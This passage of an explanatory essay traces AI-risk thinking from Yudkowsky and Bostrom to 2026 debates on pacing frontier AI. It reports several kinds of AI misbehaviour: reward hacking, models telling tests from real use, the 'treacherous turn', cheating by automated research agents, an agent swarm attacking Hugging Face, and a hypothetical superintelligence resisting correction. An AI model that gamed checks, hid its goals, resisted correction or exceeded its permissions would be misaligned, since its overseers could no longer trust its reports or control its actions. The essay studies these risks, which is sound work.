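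If the wishes did not agree, he wanted the AI to stop and report failure. It must never force an answer, because "humanity wants nothing in particular" might be true. The programmers could then try other reasonable definitions of what people want, but he suggested a limit of about three, since anyone who tried sixteen would be choosing the answer they liked.

Agreement among most people could lead to a worse outcome than disagreement. He asked what would happen if only 20% of people cared about fairness after the AI had extrapolated their wishes. The other 80% might agree that anyone with enough computing power could create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from all later decisions. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to rule it out with a bill of rights, because he expected that if he wrote down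 ten rights, he would get at least three of them wrong.

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. The programmers could be allowed to stop the process but not to direct it. But a good future might also look horrifying. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have vetoed it on learning that black and white people could marry. To protect people without blocking moral progress, the judge would have to veto some shocking futures and accept others. Yudkowsky did not claim to have solved this problem, and he left open whether the final theory would require a judge at all.

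A model detailed enough to predict a person's moral growth might be conscious, in which case the AI would create billions of people, consult them, and then delete them. He hoped rougher models would be enough, but worried that they might introduce biases of their own.

### How Yudkowsky remembered his change of mind

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky recalled making "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" about morality at sixteen. It led him to think he only needed to create a powerful self-improving process and send it on its way. He said the problem made him so uncomfortable that he did not admit it existed until he was twenty.

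He gave a fuller account in blog posts in the autumn of 2008. In *A Prodigy of Refutation*, he wrote that the people who had warned him about AI mostly had bad arguments, and that he had taken his success in refuting them as support for his own view. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes an argument he had once considered almost formal. He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, nothing is at stake, so people should plan for the case in which it does have meaning, and in that case a superintelligence would discover it. He later saw that he had confused what is right with what would persuade any possible mind. There may be no argument that persuades every mind, and a superintelligence will not act on a true moral claim that does not move it.

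By his account, he gave up the old view gradually. He began working on an AI's goals as a precaution, and the technical work made the old view harder to believe. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he dated the final break to when he understood the general idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes. Natural selection is one such process, and it produces eyes and wings without any concern for the animals that have them.

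He wrote these recollections when he had a strong interest in warning others against the same mistake. He admitted that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events and even the years. The older documents support the gradual version. He turned twenty in September 1999, but in April 2001 he still thought it "probably true" that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and *Creating Friendly AI* leaves room for an objective morality that the AI might discover. By May 2004 he was writing that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for the AI he had in mind.

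### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will*, a 2012 paper by Nick Bostrom, gave the mature view its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles and a point can move along one without moving along the other. A superintelligence's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible.

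The argument depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. These skills are useful for any goal, so having them does not commit an agent to a particular one. He allowed for a few exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only which minds are possible, not how likely engineers are to build a paperclip maximiser or whether their usual methods tend to produce something kinder.

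Moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, can reply that goals themselves can be irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he does not mind pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He knows all the facts and plans well, yet his preference seems irrational. If it is, an agent that would trade every living person for paperclips may be making the same kind of error on a larger scale, and a mind superhuman in every kind of reasoning should notice it.

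Bostrom anticipated this reply. He argued that even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand them. His answer is sound, but it defends the thesis by narrowing the meaning of intelligence. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. The intelligence explosion seems to require a fully general intelligence, which would presumably include the ability to reflect on its own goals. The orthogonality thesis, however, is plausible only if intelligence means skill at achieving the goals a system already has.

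The machine in the Riemann story could still do all its damage with the narrower skill. It needs to design computers, obtain energy and defeat resistance, and none of these tasks obviously requires asking whether its goal is worth pursuing. The realist's reply would make people safe only if no machine could become that good at science and strategy without also coming to understand morality and being moved by it.

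## How later AI safety restated the danger

By 2004 Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving machine could go from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it within weeks or hours. He also thought that its intelligence would not make its goals good, and that people might be unable to correct those goals afterwards. Most later writers on AI safety agreed with him about goals. They disagreed about how much of the danger depended on an explosion, and some described serious dangers that could arise without one.

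### The explosion with fewer assumptions

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They tried to avoid the claims that critics found easiest to attack, so they did not assume that Moore's Law would continue, that software would improve as fast as hardware, or that AI progress was accelerating. They also did not tell detailed stories about how the explosion would unfold, because each added detail makes a story less likely to be true, even if it makes the story more convincing. A story with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has about a 33% chance of being right.

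Muehlhauser and Salamon based their case on the advantages a digital mind would have over a brain. The skull limits the size of a brain, but a company can give a program more hardware. Programmers can also edit the program and test the result, and they can copy it. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a copy of an AI researcher could be ready in minutes. Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that if people built human-level AI, machines far above that level would probably follow.

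Some later work on AI safety kept the idea of runaway improvement but dropped the smooth curves that often came with it. Its point about copying looks stronger now that AI companies run many copies of a model at once, but this does not show that the copies would find improvements fast enough to sustain a runaway.

Bostrom also kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he made control of the resulting machine the central problem. He described the speed of takeoff as the design effort that goes into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. Once the system does most of the design work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster only if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom thought a takeoff would probably be explosive and that the leading project might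 get far enough ahead to dominate the world, in which case the goals of one machine could decide everybody's future.

Bostrom also developed an argument Steve Omohundro made in 2008, that very different goals lead to some of the same subgoals. A machine that counts grains of sand and a machine that makes paperclips will both do better if nobody switches them off and if they get more computers. People can therefore expect trouble from such a machine without knowing its goal. Good behaviour in a test is poor evidence that a machine's goals are good, because a weak machine with bad goals has a reason to cooperate for as long as people can stop it. Bostrom called the change in behaviour that would follow the "treacherous turn".

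Recent evidence makes this worry about testing more pressing. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. A model can recognise a test without having a hidden goal, so this is not a treacherous turn, but it makes good test results less reassuring. Bostrom's picture of a machine with one explicit final goal fits today's language models less well. Developers train these models on human writing and then adjust their behaviour, without writing down a final goal for them. The models also usually understand what people mean by an instruction, though they may not follow it.

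### Accidents without superintelligence

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that talk of superintelligence often made the discussion needlessly speculative. They were six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they studied accidents, meaning harmful results that the designers of a system did not intend. Much of their paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a system gets a numerical reward for what it does and learns to behave in ways that earn more. Their main example was a robot that cleans an office, which can go wrong in five ways:

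1. It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route to the mess.
2. It earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. This is "reward hacking".
3. It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it cannot ask about every object.
4. While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
5. It learns to clean in an office, and its habits turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

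The obvious remedies tend to fail. If the designers penalise any change to the room, the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing it too. They could instead compare what the robot does with what would happen if it did nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. They could also limit the robot's influence, using a standard measure of how precisely it can control its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not.

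"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) keeps Yudkowsky's concern that what designers ask for may differ from what they want, but it drops the intelligence explosion and the need to succeed on the first attempt. Designers of a simple system can often notice a fault and correct it without much harm, so they can study such faults by experiment. Amodei and colleagues still expected the problems to become more important as AI became more capable.

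The approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has fared well, and reward hacking is now a standard failure that researchers measure. But the paper classifies accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so it can miss other causes. For example, a hospital might buy a system for a purpose it does not suit, or give nobody the authority to switch it off. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original five problems with real cases to find what the classification leaves out.

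In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell criticised the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective at all. If the objective is slightly wrong, a more capable machine will do more damage in pursuing it. He proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from what people do.

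A model that Russell developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues shows why uncertainty could make a machine accept being switched off. Suppose a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but does not know U. If it acts at once, it can expect the average value of U. If it switches itself off, it gets zero. If it asks first, and the person allows only good actions, it can expect

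average of max(U, 0),

which is never less than either of the others. For example, let there be a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and asking is worth 6. If the person gives the wrong answer in a share e of cases, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should still ask as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time.

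Russell worried about superintelligence, but his diagnosis does not depend on an intelligence explosion. His remedy resembles the AI Yudkowsky described in 2001, which treated its description of its goal as a hypothesis. Both have the same weakness, because a robot that becomes sure of the wrong preferences no longer has a reason to ask people what they want. Amodei and colleagues had already written that practical systems able to model people well enough to avoid side effects were a long way off.

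So far the proposal has influenced theory more than products. Companies train models on human preferences, often by asking people to compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. But the reward comes from an estimate of those preferences, and this basic procedure doesn't make the model treat the estimate as uncertain. The method can reward flattery, because people may prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is true.

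### Gradual takeoff and many services

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, expected AI progress to accelerate but doubted that it would do so suddenly. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that people usually work out how to make a slightly worse version of something before they can make the thing itself. A machine slightly worse than a superintelligence would transform the economy and warfare, so superintelligence would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed. Those changes would begin earlier than in a sudden takeoff.

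Yudkowsky had taken the rise of human intelligence as evidence that a small change in design can greatly increase ability. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so large gains were available once it began to favour that skill. AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can, so they are less likely to leave such gains unused.

People in this debate mean different things by "slow". AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, notes that a slow takeoff in *Superintelligence* lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff requires only that world output double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a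 2023 blog post, reports that the researcher Tom Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do them all. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. The post compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still dangerous to ski.

Useful but limited AI has arrived before superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. World output has not yet doubled in four years, so Christiano's test is still unresolved. The result may also come too late, since companies take years to reorganise around a new technology and a system could escape control before its effects show up in economic statistics.

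Eric Drexler, whose ideas about nanotechnology had frightened many Singularitarians, also kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, but in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) he dropped the machine that rewrites itself. He reasoned that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up human tasks, including those that make up AI research, and so will speed up the research itself. In his account, the improvement happens across the whole process of research and development. He did not expect a single agent that transformed itself to be the shortest route to an explosion, because it would be harder to build than tools that did the same work.

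Drexler expected this process to produce a growing range of services, each with a limited task. A translation service could contain a great deal of knowledge about psychology, history and chemistry, because that knowledge improves translations, but its task ends when it has translated the text. He used the orthogonality thesis against Bostrom's argument about shared subgoals. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that takes an hour to achieve and gives it no reason to preserve itself or gather resources.

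This shows that a highly intelligent service could be safe, but not that companies would limit themselves to such services. Drexler warned that the services could help malicious people or make dangerous agents easier to build. He described the automation of AI research well, years before companies relied on it. However, he argued that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value, and companies now sell general models that work as agents on many kinds of task. Customers evidently value a system that can complete a long job, even when narrower services could do each part.

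### One bad measure at three levels

Suppose a company wants to solve its customers' problems and measures its success by the share of complaints marked as closed. This is a poor measure because someone can close a complaint without solving the problem.

Today, a company might train an AI agent to answer complaints and reward it for closing them. Out of 1,000 complaints, the agent solves 700 and closes another 200 by giving replies so tiresome that the customers stop writing. It scores 90%, although it has helped only 70% of the customers. A manager who rings fifty customers with closed complaints will find about eleven who are still unhappy, and the company can then change the reward. Amodei and colleagues call this reward hacking. It is also an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. Agents can do harm in other ways without being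 superintelligent. In several tests in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems.

Next, the company uses an automated researcher to develop better complaint-handling models and scores its methods by the same measure. The researcher tries 150 methods. Some teach a model to solve problems and others teach it to tire customers out, but the score does not distinguish between them. The top-scoring method may also have been lucky. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of two points, the top score would be about five points too high. The company may then build that method into many products. Ringing fifty customers would still help, but only if the company does not leave the checking to the automated researcher.

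Researchers have begun to test this kind of automation on alignment, the later name for the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Each agent read earlier work, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and spent about half an hour training a model on one chip. A separate program then scored the result.

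Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks, but none of it on a third, would get zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had suggested combining several rewards, but warned that some bad behaviour might score well on all of them.

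For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, as Goodhart's law would predict. Experienced safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated methods beat the best human ideas on all seven. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each agent score was the best of about 150 noisy ones.

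Chen and colleagues found and excluded cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, some built training data that imitated a benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The figure covers only detected cheating. The automated reviewer that approved each method ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

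The results are encouraging for failures that people already know how to measure, and Chen and colleagues chose their ten partly because they were measurable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a danger in the rest of the field, where much of the work is hard to define and check. Even if no agent cheats, automated research could look convincing while containing a systematic error that neither people nor other agents notice. The developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe. In the complaints example, this could happen if both people and agents took a customer's silence to mean satisfaction.

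Finally, a self-improving superintelligence might have the goal of keeping the share of closed complaints as high as possible. It would understand that customers want their problems solved, but this would not change its goal. It might take over the records or prevent anyone from complaining. It would also have a reason to stop the company from changing the measure, and every improvement to itself would make it better at doing so. The manager might discover the problem by ringing fifty customers, but could no longer do anything about it.

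The company makes the same mistake at all three levels. A system that is better at raising the score is not necessarily better at helping customers, but it has more ways to exploit the mistake, and the company is less likely to notice and correct it.

The superintelligence is also much more speculative than the other two. A system rewarded for closing complaints might not adopt that as its goal. Drexler stressed that reinforcement learning need not produce a system that seeks reward, since reward is a tool for shaping behaviour during training. The system might learn only a set of habits, which would be less dangerous, or it might acquire another goal that nobody intended. Nobody has built a self-improving superintelligence, so there is no evidence of which would happen.

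### Why the explosion came back

Researchers who studied the cleaning robot did not have to decide whether to believe in an intelligence explosion. The automation of AI research has made the question harder to avoid. In the 1990s an explosion seemed to require a seed AI, which nobody knew how to build. Drexler's version requires only that AI take over more and more research tasks, which is already happening. It also lets people estimate how strong the feedback is, as METR did at Anthropic, instead of arguing only about what an imaginary machine could do.

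Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. They do not predict which will happen. The idea of such an acceleration, once discussed on the Extropians' e-mail list, now appears in a report with more than 100 expert contributors, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

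Recent work on the intelligence explosion also considers a wider range of dangers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, much as Solomonoff had imagined in 1985. People might then have to deal in quick succession with new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, a race to claim resources in space, and digital beings whose welfare matters morally. Yudkowsky had expected almost everything to depend on the goals of the first superintelligence. Forethought argues that even if those goals were good, people could still make disastrous decisions because they had too little time to think.

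Automation could help with safety too. Chen and colleagues spent about $4 an hour to run each automated researcher and paid human researchers $150 an hour, so a company could afford much more safety research than it does now. But agents do best at work that a program can score, such as increasing the number of problems a model solves, and much capability research is of that kind. Some of the most important safety questions, such as whether a model is hiding what it knows, have no reliable score. If AI speeds up capability research more than it speeds up work on those questions, safety will fall further behind even as safety research grows.

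## From hastening superintelligence to slowing it

If safety research is falling behind, one remedy is to slow down the rest of AI research. Most Singularitarians ruled this out in 2000. The institute that Yudkowsky and his backers created now campaigns for an international halt, and in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted a slower pace.

### How the Institute changed its mind

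With money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to speed up the development of AI. According to *The Plan to Singularity*, he had once meant to run the finished program on computers all over the Internet but dropped the idea, mainly because it would attract regulation and protest. He hoped the public would not notice the project but doubted that its obscurity would last, so he called the ethics of leaving out "the average guy" "somewhat moot".

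The purpose changed as he came to think that a superintelligence would be benevolent only if its designers made it so. In 2005 the Institute moved to Silicon Valley and began to focus on finding and managing risks. By the time of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), its stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The Institute had dropped its target date, and its researchers admitted that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within a few decades.

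They still thought an explosion might be sudden. They believed the hard part of AI was the software, so by the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be more than enough computers to run many fast copies of it. This part of the case has weakened, because developers have since made much of their progress by using far more computing power, and chips are now scarce.

Yudkowsky and colleagues considered restricting AI, as Bill Joy had proposed, but decided against it. They argued that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because AI promised enormous benefits and an advantage over competitors. This objection is milder than Nonsuppression, since it concerns only whether a ban would work. They had also stopped recommending haste, and wanted research on how countries could avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

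Their main hope was still Friendly AI, and they wanted something close to mathematical proof that it would stay friendly. A self-improving AI might make a million successive changes to its own code. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be 63%. Proof seemed possible because computer chips are almost perfectly predictable. The AI's makers might prove what it was trying to do, though they could not prove that it would succeed. Similarly, inspecting Deep Blue could show that it looks for winning positions, but not that it will win.

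A theorem in logic was an obstacle to this hope. Suppose an AI will hand over to a successor only after proving that whatever the successor does will be safe, and the successor will likewise act only on proof. The AI must then prove that anything its successor proves is true, which it cannot do if both use the same system of proof. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system of this kind can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it already proves. The Institute's researchers found partial solutions. For example, an AI can trust a successor that uses a slightly weaker system, but the systems then get weaker with every round of self-improvement.

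The Institute made such technical work its priority when it became MIRI in 2013. In December 2020 it announced that a line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In March 2023, when other researchers called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that this was too little and asked for an indefinite worldwide stop. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of research, explaining that alignment research was moving much too slowly to be ready in time and that the public and politicians had become more willing to listen since the release of ChatGPT. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better.

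MIRI had thus come to favour the kind of treaty it had dismissed in 2010, and it now depended on the public that Yudkowsky had once hoped would not notice. The failure of its own research made a treaty look better by comparison, but was not evidence that a treaty would work. The most capable models now need tens of thousands of specialised chips, unlike the technologies Joy had feared, which would require only knowledge. Only a few companies can make these chips, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide, which makes a treaty more workable.

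### The case for stopping

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The claim in the title is conditional. It says what will happen if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and today's understanding. The argument has five steps:

1. Engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. They choose a procedure that adjusts an enormous number of values inside the system, but they do not know what those values mean.
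2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks tends to make it pursue goals, though these need not be the goals its makers wanted.
3. Very few possible goals are best served by a world that still has people in it.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Engineers normally learn from failure, but nobody would survive the first failure of a system able to win.

For the second step, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of sweeteners. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. It produced people who like sweetness, and some of them invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An observer who knew only what selection had rewarded would hardly have predicted this. Similarly, a system trained to please its users might end up pursuing a substitute for pleased users, much as sucralose is a substitute for honey. This extends Yudkowsky's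 old objection to Hibbard from one proposed design to all of current practice.

The fifth step explains why a good safety record would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose a safety method has worked on ten generations of models. By a standard rule of thumb, the chance that it fails on the next generation is one in twelve, if that generation is like the others. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be different, because the earlier models could not have taken over even if they had tried.

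They recommend making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Countries that signed the treaty would have to be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by force. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient methods. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a given set of chips could do 243 times as much after five years, so a limit on chips alone would soon be useless.

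William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, gave one of the most serious replies in a review soon after the book came out. He thought the comparison with evolution was misleading because developers can, to some extent, test AIs in strange environments, look inside them and correct what they find, none of which was possible in evolution. He also denied that slightly wrong goals must lead to catastrophe. An AI might care about several things, dislike risk, and prefer a bargain with people to gambling on seizing everything.

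He also objected that developers would be limited to one try only if ability jumped suddenly. If ability rises gradually, they will see failures in systems too weak to win, and can use those systems to help make the next ones safe. Clara Collier made the related complaint in *Asterisk* that the book relied on an intelligence explosion but hardly argued for one.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that even gradual progress must produce a first system able to win against humanity. That is true, but with gradual progress this system will closely resemble its predecessor, so what developers learned from the earlier system is more likely to apply. However, models have become better at telling tests from real use, which may make the most important failures the hardest to detect.

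The book makes a good case that nobody should be confident in present methods, and a weaker one that failure is nearly certain. Yudkowsky's failed forecast about nanotechnology is a reason to discount his confidence. But the case for a halt does not require near-certainty. By the simple calculation used earlier for Solidarity, which assumes today's death rate, a year's delay saves lives if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. An indefinite halt is harder to justify because each further year must lower the risk by that much again.

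### Hastening without steering

A new movement took up the goal of hastening superintelligence while Yudkowsky was giving it up. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", dates from a newsletter that four people published under pseudonyms in May 2022. The best known of them is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023. Investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

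Its founders want civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use. They draw on the physicist Jeremy England's theory linking the origin of life to the spreading out of energy, and conclude that growth fulfils the purpose of the universe. They think that AI will speed up this growth, that the danger of extinction is negligible, and that free markets would deal with any danger better than governments.

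All this resembles Nonsuppression, but Yudkowsky wanted speed so that a mind with a conscience would arrive before a weapon without one. Effective accelerationists do not aim for a particular kind of mind and mostly leave its goals to competition. Verdon's version would not have counted as Singularitarian, since the principle of Ultratechnology excluded any singularity that history's purpose makes inevitable. It is also a poor argument, because a natural tendency towards something does not mean that people ought to pursue it. The journalist Ellen Huet called some of the movement's ideas "deeply unsettling", especially the thought that natural selection could lead AI to replace people.

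Its supporters have a better argument about power. The plan to build one benevolent superintelligence has a real weakness, which is that a single mistake or tyrant could decide everybody's future. Having many AIs with many owners avoids this. Competition makes companies serve customers who can go elsewhere, but it does much less for people who never bought the product, such as patients whose hospital loses its computers in an AI's cyberattack. It would do nothing about an AI that had enough resources to need no customers.

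Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has given MIRI several million dollars, proposed a compromise in 2023 that he called "d/acc". He would speed up technologies that favour defence, such as better computer security and protection against epidemics. His proposal is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, and it returns to the idea of steering which technologies are developed first.

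### Preparing for more than one danger

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper on the many decisions people might have to make in quick succession, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI systems' capacity for research is growing hundreds of times as fast as people's. They therefore expect total research capacity to rise steeply once AI matches human researchers, and a century of progress could fit into a decade or less.

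"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" asks readers to imagine the last hundred years compressed into ten. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days, would have lasted about 31 hours. Courts, parliaments and treaty negotiations would not speed up to match, because they depend on people, who need time to read, argue and sleep.

An early Singularitarian would have replied that a friendly superintelligence could handle all such problems once it arrived. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many of them can wait for better AI, but they think some decisions will come too early for that or be too hard to reverse. For example, a dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order. If AI systems replace these people and obey whoever controls the systems, a small group could seize a country before anyone had a superintelligence to consult.

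They therefore want people to start now on preventing extreme concentrations of power, writing laws for space and digital minds, and putting AI that improves officials' reasoning into use before the most disruptive technologies arrive. This gives lawyers and legislators work that the Singularitarians had reserved for programmers. The broader agenda has value if the risk of AI killing everyone is well below certainty, though Yudkowsky and Soares would say that none of it matters if that happens. Some of it, such as preventing a few people from controlling AI, would be worth doing even if progress never became explosive.

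### The calls for pacing

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and lead author of the 2016 paper on the cleaning robot, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, so that work on the risks could keep up.

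Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, at Anthropic as well as elsewhere. His second was an incident in July, when a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the Internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

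Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so he thought an extra year or two would now be very useful. This is close to Bostrom's advice to develop the technology quickly and pause near the end. It also resembles Yudkowsky's claim in 2000 that waiting would change nothing, except that Amodei could say what people would do with the time.

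His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee so that they could check its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government support where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

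Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised the same access, and Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doubted that the industry needed to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. Such separate delays help only a little, because the company that worries least will release first, as in the unilateralist's curse.

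President Trump rejected a slowdown. Two days after the essay, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his view that whoever wins with AI wins. He also said the country needed no guardrail beyond a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributed his refusal to rivalry with China and described Congress as divided and inactive.

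China's reaction was hostile too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* as describing the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and keep America dominant. The suspicion was understandable. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains, so he was asking a rival to cooperate while trying to keep it behind.

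The two governments have taken small steps since then. They set up a line for reporting AI incidents, and on 20 November Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails", though he gave no details (Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026)). In September, Trump had also signed a voluntary accord with six companies. According to Amodei, it recommends measures similar to embedding outside evaluators.

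### What the companies have slowed

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might then build it first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not. MIRI already believes that they cannot with present methods, so the two disagree mostly about the size of the risk and about whether a treaty could bind China. The worry about authoritarian states is also the old argument for Nonsuppression, although Amodei wants regulation.

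He asked for a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and limits on the pace at the frontier. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, not only before selling it. A regulator could forbid the release of a model that was too dangerous. States could pass stricter laws, and obeying the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

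The speed limit would require companies to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. A Chinese version of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, gives the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days at first, with exceptions for safety work. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Amodei compared the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, so it directly addresses the chain reaction that Yudkowsky feared.

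A fixed wait limits an explosion in the same way as a fixed time for testing. A 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, and a 14-day wait allows at most 26. If each generation doubled what AI could do, capability could grow 16-fold in a year with the 90-day wait and 67-million-fold with the 14-day wait. No company yet produces close to 26 generations a year, so the 14-day rule hardly constrains Anthropic at present. Older models can also keep doing research during the wait.

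Anthropic gave up more by postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News adds that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability research to safety and security, while smaller experiments continued.

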